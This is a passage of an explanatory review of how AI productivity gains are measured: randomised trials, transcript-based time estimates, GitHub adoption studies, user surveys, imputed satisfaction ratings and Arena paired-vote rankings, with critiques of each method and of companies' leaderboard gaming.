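If people will not work without AI, researchers can give everyone an assistant and randomise which one they get. Most field experiments with programmers have instead compared having AI with not having it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that such experiments cannot show whether one model helps more than another.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, reports a pilot of this design. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same language-model training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

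Setting the task prevents participants from holding back work that they would rather do with AI. Counting only active human time also avoids some confusion about parallel agents, although an agent that makes more progress while its user is away will then seem to save more time. But people no longer work on projects they know, which was the first trial's main advantage. A model may also help more with speeding up one script than with the rest of a researcher's job. Because nobody worked without AI, the 1.8 measures how much faster people were on this task with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, not how much time either model saved compared with working alone.

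## Estimates from usage logs and records of output

Many developers in METR's second trial did not want to give up AI for half of their tasks. Usage logs and records of finished work avoid this problem because they record people working as they normally would. But they cover only what people did, so to estimate a gain, researchers still have to work out what would have happened without AI. They also have to decide which tasks to estimate the gain for, because people take on different tasks once they have an assistant.

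### Faster at which tasks?

*Uplift* is the factor or percentage by which access to AI raises what a person gets done, and it depends on the set of tasks. METR illustrates this in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and makes four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight code changes. METR distinguishes three measures of the improvement:

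- **Uplift on old tasks** compares how long the old day's work takes without AI and with it. It took 8 hours and now takes 6, so the uplift is 8/6, or 33%.
- **Uplift on new tasks** makes the same comparison for the new day's work. It takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without, so the uplift is 12/8, or 50%.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more the new day's output is worth than the old day's.

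The gain in value depends on how well extra code changes make up for a lack of extra documents. METR assumes for illustration that a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. The old day is then worth 4 and the new one √32, or about 5.66, which is 41% more.

The increase in value normally lies between the other two measures because people choose their tasks. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of everything but chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value rose by at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but chose four documents and four code changes instead. The old day must therefore have been worth at least two thirds of the new one, so value rose by at most 50%.

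The range widens quickly as AI gets better at one kind of task. In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour:

| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, asks how the answer changes if one measures the share of time that AI speeds up before or after people start using it. If that share is s and AI makes those tasks k times as fast, then:

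uplift on old tasks = 1 / (1 − s + s/k), with s measured before AI

uplift on new tasks = 1 − s + s × k, with s measured after AI

Suppose an engineer spends half the day on code changes both before and after adopting AI, and AI makes those changes five times faster. The estimated uplift is 67% if the calculation starts from a working day without AI, and 200% if it starts from a working day with AI. A survey that asks people what share of their work AI speeds up, and by how much, therefore needs to specify which of these days it means.

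### Cheap tasks and bad choices

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that value lies between the other two measures if people choose the best mix of tasks for the time they have, and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Economists have a similar result for the cost of living, whose rise lies between inflation measured with the goods people used to buy and inflation measured with the goods they buy now.

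In practice, people choose tasks by how much time they *think* AI saves, and METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong about that. Suppose the engineer in the first example makes this mistake and spends the time saved on code changes writing two more documents. The day's six documents and four code changes would have taken 10 hours without AI, so uplift is 25% on new tasks, compared with 33% on old tasks. Value rises by 22%. METR also notes that people may choose tasks for what they will learn from them, and that there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

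Even when people choose well, uplift on new tasks can greatly overstate the gain in value if they would never have done some of those tasks by hand. METR calls tasks like these "Cadillac tasks". One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors had built almost no personal apps, but he began building them when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks may help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

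### Estimating time from transcripts

Logs of work with AI contain the tasks people do now, so estimates based on them are closest to uplift on new tasks. In early 2026, METR tested such a method on 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They came from seven members of METR's technical staff and covered one month. The calculation had four steps:

1. GPT-4o summarised what the agent did in each long session and kept the code changes in full.
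2. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output without AI. Its instructions were to count nothing for failed or abandoned requests, or for work that existed only because of the agent, such as setting it up.
3. To estimate the time spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if several sessions were running.
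4. For each person and day, METR divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it.

By this measure, someone who typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows worked for two hours. If GPT-5 estimated that the output would have taken ten hours by hand, the time savings factor was 5. Across the seven people, the factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by its own staff, 26 of which were for transcripts of the staff member's own sessions. GPT-5 was usually within a factor of two or three. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83, so the model was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. But correlation cannot detect a constant bias. Estimates that were all twice the true time would correlate perfectly with it and still double the time savings factor. GPT-5 did give a longer time than the staff member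 in most of the 34 cases.

The typing windows may add to this bias. If someone reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, that half hour isn't counted as time spent with AI, even though checking is often a large part of the work.

METR describes the factor as a soft upper bound on the true gain, mainly because of which tasks people choose to do with AI. In an Anthropic survey, staff reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise. In a sample of eight pull requests from one METR employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. The transcripts also leave out work done without Claude Code. If someone spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day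 is 2.5.

The bound is soft because people may gain even more from AI tools that these logs don't cover, though METR doubts that these seven did. Several of the seven estimated the factor for their own days, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated one.

The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's first trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it could not capture a gain from running agents in parallel. However, people may use the extra capacity for less valuable tasks. METR suggests applying the transcript method to work from a randomised trial, which would show how far the factor is from the measured effect.

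### From conversations to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used a similar method in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a report for Anthropic. They sampled 100,000 conversations from the Claude website and had Claude estimate how long the tasks would take with and without AI. METR summarises how they turned these estimates into a figure for the whole economy. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, counting better-paid work more heavily, and it cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes the work five times as fast. The gain is then:

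0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.177

METR puts this at roughly 17%. Over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, the figure in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, an approximation economists use to add up improvements in different parts of an economy. Using it here assumes that when a task takes less time, people do more of it, just enough that the total time they spend on it stays the same. If people did the same amount of each task as before, an 80% saving on 11% of their time would raise productivity by only about 10%.

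METR objects that the 11% and the 80% describe different things. The 11% refers to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and each of these is a group of many tasks. One entry covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude may be five times as fast at writing a memo from material that the user supplies, but the rest of the work in that group may not have sped up as much. If the speed-up applied to only a quarter of the time in each group, the same formula would give about 4%.

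People are also more likely to bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most, so the 80% figure is too high for other tasks. Another weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the model estimates the times with little information about users' expertise, workflows and constraints.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to finished code. It took 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI had accepted into the public code of Codex, its programming agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch had three models estimate how long one engineer would need to write each change without AI, and used the median. It divided those hours equally among the days the contributor had worked on the change, then added up each day's hours for 41 core contributors.

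In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these contributors' working days produced output equal to at least 24 hours of unassisted work, more than anyone can do in a day. A year later, the share was 8%. The 2% figure represents only two days out of 101. The share was 1% or less in the following two quarters, so most of the rise came in 2026.

The result is less certain than the 24-hour line suggests. The models agreed closely on which changes would take longer, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day's output that one model put at 24 hours of work could be about ten hours by another's estimate. The trend is more reliable than the number of hours because the same models judged every quarter. It could still be misleading if AI-written code has come to look like more work than it is.

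Like METR, Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The data also don't include how long the engineers worked, so they can't be used to calculate a speed-up factor.

We can estimate the value of a rise in code output if we know how much coding matters to overall output. Kwa considers researchers who spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code. In the simplest model, their overall output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. METR's square-root formula for the engineer follows the same rule. Other assumptions give factors between 2.33 and 2.91. All these estimates are too high if part of the eightfold rise is just wordier code.

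### From lines of code to released software

Researchers can also compare people who adopt AI with similar people who don't, which avoids having to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) does this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It uses a *matched event study*, in which the event is the week a developer first uses an AI tool.

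Demirer and colleagues dated these events from Microsoft's records of GitHub Copilot use and from traces that other tools leave in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many of them may have used AI privately. For each pair, they then calculated:

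effect = (adopter's output after ÷ before) − (match's output after ÷ before)

If an adopter goes from 4 to 9 units of output a week and the match goes from 4 to 5, their outputs are 2.25 and 1.25 times their starting levels. The effect is 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, an increase of 100% of the starting level.

They applied this to several kinds of output. A *commit* is a set of changes that a programmer saves with a short description, and a *release* is a finished version for people to use. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

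| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | about 1,630 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | about 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | about 150 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | about 30 |

The often-quoted 180% is a sum of estimates for different developers, as the study did not follow one group through all three kinds of tool. The autocomplete users subscribed to Copilot in 2022, while the others started using agents in 2025.

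It is also an average of individual percentages, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 30, their average increase is 125%, but their total rises by only 57%, from 21 to 33. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

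Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to check the code, fit it into the project and decide when to release it. They describe each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and with human effort held constant, the model is:

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

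Here A is the factor by which output grew at the previous stage. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines of code, which by this formula should multiply the number of files they worked on by about 1.54. The measured factor was 1.51. By the same formula, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

The researchers chose the model's two parameters to match these same figures, so the close fit is not strong evidence for bottlenecks. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code, though Demirer and colleagues argue that wordier code cannot explain why the gains keep shrinking from commits to releases. But the release figures come from a much smaller group, because the method needs developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. The figures also vary by tool, with releases rising by 29% with Claude Code and hardly at all with Codex or Copilot's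 interactive agent.

App store ratings give some indication of whether people use the additional software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have the time to discover them, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is correct.

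### What matching cannot rule out

Matching makes adopters and non-adopters similar in past activity, but their plans may still differ. A developer may install a coding agent because a big project is about to start, and would have written more code even without the agent. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two non-AI products. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, also became much more active at first. The increase disappeared for GitHub Pro and settled at 23% for Docker, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

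This makes it unlikely that busy periods explain most of the effect, but people who take up an AI agent may still have more ambitious plans than people who take up Docker. Because adopters are compared with developers from a year earlier, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in between, such as the job market.

Randomised experiments offer another check, but only for autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues consider their 36% rise in commits consistent with the 26% rise in completed tasks that Cui and colleagues found at three companies. But pull requests, which are probably closer to completed tasks than commits are, rose by only 11% in Demirer and colleagues' study.

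Another analysis of GitHub, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), found a far smaller effect. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the code of 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US and raised quarterly output by 3.6%. An average across all developers will be lower than one for adopters, because it includes people who use AI little or not at all. Even so, the gap between 3.6% and 180% shows how much these estimates depend on the method and on what counts as output.

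### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for more than two years. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise.

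AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By this measure, AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike. It might have come from pressure to meet the target, or from AI that affected everyone, such as automatic code review. They therefore estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09.

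Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18% after adoption. Neither gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues believe these methods understate gains that grow with use.

When managers count pull requests, developers have a reason to split their work into smaller ones. That does not seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But neither check measures whether the additional code was useful.

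The count also left out the added load on reviewers and the rise in AI spending. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. The stable share of reversals is reassuring, but it covers only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change.

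He et al. found a gain of 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This may help reconcile their results with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects.

The two studies of output disagree about why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models, because early adopters of Claude Code became much more productive after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The study by He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use, while AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after any new model. Both explanations are uncertain, because by 2026 the company had too few developers without AI for a precise comparison, and because productive developers accumulate more use by writing more code.

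### Roles and breakdowns in 249,834 conversations

Chat logs cover a much wider range of work than code records. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the Claude website in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an automated system at Anthropic labelled each conversation using the researchers' definitions and gave them only summaries and counts for groups of conversations.

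In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. In 18%, Claude did all or nearly all of the work. That share was 59% for making presentations but only 5% for personal medical questions. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial matters, compared with 13% of those where a mistake could have severe consequences.

About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained what Shao and colleagues call friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of these cases, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request, and each problem made the other worse. Claude alone caused 39% and the user alone 19%. Incomplete requests were also a major cause of failure in the experiments by Chang and Bean and their colleagues, where participants worked on assigned questions. The chat logs suggest that incomplete requests are also common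 when people ask their own questions.

People tried to fix the problem in 79% of the conversations with friction. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 82% of conversations. Rephrasing the request worked less well. Users who challenged Claude may have known more about the subject or had problems that were easier to solve, so these figures do not show that users should challenge Claude more often.

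For each label, the researchers compared a model's choices with their own on ten conversations, and at first the two agreed 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until the agreement on those conversations was perfect, but this doesn't show how accurate the labels are on other conversations. The 49.7% includes friction as minor as a question that the user clears up in a few seconds, so it is not a failure rate.

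Conversation logs cannot measure a gain over working alone, because they don't record how people would have done the same tasks without the assistant. Someone who fixes a spreadsheet with Claude in ten minutes might otherwise have spent a day on it, found the answer on the web in five minutes, or left the spreadsheet as it was, and the transcript would be the same in each case. Logs also end when the chat does, so unless users leave a rating, as they do on some live platforms, the researcher has to guess whether a person left with a good answer or gave up.

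## Surveys, satisfaction ratings and live comparisons

Researchers can ask users about some of what logs leave out. Someone who has used an assistant can estimate how much time it saved, rate how satisfied they are, or pick the better of two assistants. These answers can differ, since users may be satisfied with a chatbot that saves them no time. Someone who prefers one assistant to another might also have done better without using either.

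### Expected and measured time savings

Researchers can check people's beliefs about how long tasks take by timing the tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that did this with 2,691 people in the US. The tasks ranged from adding 27 and 56 to writing a five-sentence product review, and each took less than five minutes without the assistant, GPT-4o.

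In one experiment, 600 people read descriptions of the tasks and predicted how long they would take alone and with help, either from AI or from another person. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and chance decided whether they had to use the chatbot or work alone. The average times per task were:

| | Alone | With the chatbot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
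| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving was not statistically significant. On the easier half of the tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. People predicted their times without AI quite well, so nearly all the error in their predictions came from the times with the chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. They expected help from another person to save only about 11 seconds, so they did not overrate help in general.

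People who used the chatbot rated their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, though the predicted difference was 0.90. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports the same combination of lower effort and unchanged time. So someone who wants to be less tired at the end of the day may have a good reason to use an assistant that saves no time.

People also expected to use AI for 33% of tasks, but participants who had the choice used it for 47%. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Using the chatbot had not corrected their beliefs about it. But the researchers measured these effects only minutes later, so some people may have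 just carried on with what they were already doing.

AI may still save time on longer work, where writing a prompt takes up a much smaller share of the total. The predictions and the measured times came from two groups, with 307 people in both. The researchers compared only the groups' averages, so we cannot tell how far off each person's prediction was.

### Asking technical workers about speed and value

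Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. One question asked how much AI sped up their tasks. Three others asked how much more valuable their work had become:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
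- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure because it includes Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done by hand. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI changes nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, even if the website adds little value.

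The differences between the three value questions are harder to explain. The first and third should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one, but the answers did not match well. Depending on which question they saw, a reader could conclude that AI had raised the value of people's work by 40% or by 100%.

To check the answers, METR gave each person points for contradictions, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and removed the 10 people with the most points. It then looked closely at the seven remaining people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. For two of them, METR could see some of the work and was confident that they had overstated the gain. Two more made claims that did not fit METR's impression of what agents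 can do. One seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little detail for METR to judge.

Checks like these catch careless answers but not mistakes that most people share. Looking back, the median respondent estimated the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR notes that this is consistent with what the developers in its first trial believed around then, but those developers were working more slowly with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned from that trial to distrust their impressions, or overcorrected.

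Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This is limited evidence of a benefit because the question was hypothetical, Claude had estimated the salaries, and an employee's gain from AI is different from the employer's.

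METR ran the survey despite these problems because it is cheap, covers many kinds of work and is easy to repeat inside AI companies. Trials may become more expensive as the tasks people must do without AI take longer. A survey can also cover things that are hard to measure otherwise, such as which capabilities have impressed people most. METR recommends surveying managers too and wants to survey the same people again. The median respondent expects a gain of 2.5 times in March 2027. A second survey could compare that forecast with the gain people report then, but the reported gain would also be a belief.

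### Filling in missing satisfaction ratings

Satisfaction is something people can report directly, but most users never leave a rating. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, present a method called PULSE that estimates the missing ratings. They tested it on the website of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, with more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 users. The method has three steps:

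1. **Collect some ratings.** Each time the agent stops working, the website asks the user to rate it from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, 1,747 in total.
2. **Predict the rest.** A model learns from the rated sessions to predict a rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded the finished code. It then predicts ratings for the other sessions.
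3. **Correct the predictions.** In the rated sessions, the researchers can see how far the predictions were from the real ratings, and they adjust the overall average by the same amount.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimate = mean prediction over all sessions + mean of (rating − prediction) over rated sessions

Suppose the model predicts an average of 3.9 stars over all sessions and 3.8 over the rated sessions, but users gave those rated sessions an average of 3.6. Its predictions for the rated sessions were 0.2 stars too high, so the corrected estimate for all sessions is 3.9 − 0.2 = 3.7. Averaging only the users' ratings would give 3.6, which is slightly too low if the rated sessions went worse than usual, as the predictions suggest.

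Chen and colleagues use a version that can give the predictions less weight:

estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

With λ = 1 this is almost the same as the simple form, and with λ = 0 the predictions have no effect. The method sets λ higher when the predictions match the ratings more closely. If unrated sessions also have a mean prediction of 3.9, then λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 3.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.65.

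The correction works only if rated and unrated sessions are alike in the ways that affect satisfaction. They were similar on most of the 15 features, but users who left ratings had sent more messages. If users who don't leave ratings are harder to please than users who do, even when their sessions look the same, the rated sessions won't show it.

### What the ratings showed about agents

Chen and colleagues used PULSE to compare versions of the OpenHands agent, randomly assigning a version to each conversation. Changing the model affected ratings the most. Ratings were 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%. Summarising old parts of the conversation sooner saved money without a noticeable loss of satisfaction.

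The predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by 39.5% on average, according to Chen and colleagues. That is surprising, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the method should reduce the width of an interval to about:

√(1 − correlation²) = √(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96 of its original size

This is a reduction of 4%, whereas a reduction of 39.5% would take a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had learned from the same rated sessions that the researchers then used for the correction. If so, it would fit those sessions much better than new ones, and the reported intervals would be too narrow. The benefit of showing a plan was statistically significant only with the predictions included, so it is uncertain.

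The researchers also compared ratings with seven programming benchmarks, matching each benchmark to similar tasks from users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven kinds of task. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark and almost 18% behind in the ratings. Across the seven kinds of task, the difference in benchmark scores between the two Claude models had a correlation of 0.66 with the difference in their ratings. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.18. With only seven points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and some of the ratings came from as few as 35 sessions.

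It is also unclear why users liked GPT-5 less. They sent it 32% fewer messages, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up, but people also send fewer messages when an agent finishes the job sooner. Extra messages are just as ambiguous. The researchers treated them as a sign of engagement in the test of showing plans, but in a sample of badly rated sessions they found that people wrote more because things kept going wrong.

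### Voting for one of two answers

Star ratings depend on what each user expects and how hard their task is. Paired voting avoids much of this problem by showing one person two answers to the same request. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie.

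Arena cannot simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β and assumes that:

chance that i beats j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The website finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

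Small leads mean very little on this scale. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, gives scores for the week to 6 September. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 (±4). Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489. An 18-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 about 53% of the time.

The two Claude models tied on Arena, but in METR's November pilot, people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast on a long research task as people with Opus 4.6. Arena voters judge replies in a chat, and two models can be almost equally good at those while differing widely on long tasks.

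A voter also hasn't used the answer yet and may not know whether it is correct. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking and gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. Arena had labelled more than 2 million factual claims from models' replies. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* reports that some models rise and others fall in the new ranking, but warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

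### Votes from people at work

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes in a code editor. Programmers who installed its free extension saw two suggested code completions, one above the other. They could accept either one with a keypress, which counted as a vote, or keep typing to reject both. The extension ordered the suggestions randomly and waited until both were ready before showing them, so a model could not win by being listed first or by answering faster.

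Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. They were unpaid and worked on their own code, unlike participants in most experiments. The median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared, enough time to read a few lines but not to find out whether the code works. People voted on only a small fraction of the suggestions they saw, and less often when the suggestions were slow to arrive.

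The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for programming, but at 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks. With at most ten models, even 0.62 could be due to chance. Chi and colleagues think the benchmarks rank models differently because they consist largely of puzzle-like problems, which made up only 18% of what their users worked on. The models ranked quite differently on puzzles than on website work, but similarly across programming languages.

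Paired votes are a better measure than acceptance rates for single suggestions, because even a programmer who accepts almost anything has to choose between two suggestions. But a vote does not show whether either suggestion saved time. Acceptance rates do not reliably show this either, since people in RealHumanEval accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b but worked faster with the 34b model.

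Comparing two answers is less practical when an agent works through a long task. Arena therefore bases its agent ranking on sessions that are each given one model at random, and measures how each session went. The first version averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether they accepted its attempts to fix mistakes. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and how often it tried to use tools that do not exist. An agent could move up the ranking by making fewer technical errors, even if its users never noticed the difference. Arena revised the signals in November 2026.

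### How companies can distort a ranking

Once a ranking matters commercially, companies have a reason to influence it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.)

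Picking the best score from several versions of a model exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

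LMArena, the company that runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. LMArena also said that any company may submit as many versions as it likes, capacity permitting.

The rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several versions privately. But if a company releases one of them, that version's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This should remove most of the advantage from luck, because a version that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again.

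Even when votes are new, companies can gain an advantage by designing a model to please voters. The Llama 4 model that Meta entered in 2025 was not the version people could download. The ranking's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies can also train on data from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. In a reply reported by The Decoder, the operators said that if this kind of tuning helps models match the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how often the answers people like also help them.

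*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) shows in simulations that someone can raise a model's rank by casting enough false votes. Arena also has to stay on good terms with paying customers while it ranks models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June.

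### Which decisions these answers can support

Estimates of time saved are useful for choosing what to measure. If most of a company's staff say that AI speeds up their reports but not their spreadsheets, a trial could start with reports. The estimates may also help predict which tools people will keep using, since participants in the experiments by Yu and colleagues often gave speed as the reason for their choice. But the estimates are a poor basis for cutting staff or promising a client earlier delivery, because the errors can be larger than the savings.

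Satisfaction ratings are well suited to comparing two versions of a product when the developer can assign users to them at random. The ratings show which version users prefer, and a sudden drop can reveal a fault that the benchmarks missed. Comparing ratings of two different products is much riskier, because their users may have different expectations and use them for different tasks.

Votes can help a buyer narrow down a long list of chatbots. In September 2026, Fable 5 cost twice as much per word as Opus 4.6, according to IT之家. For someone who mainly asks questions like those of Arena's voters, a tie in the ranking is a reason to buy the cheaper model. A research team should first try both on its own work, because the difference in METR's pilot could easily be worth the higher price. A buyer deciding whether to use an assistant at all needs a comparison with people who work without one,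 which neither votes nor ratings provide.

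## Language models in place of human users

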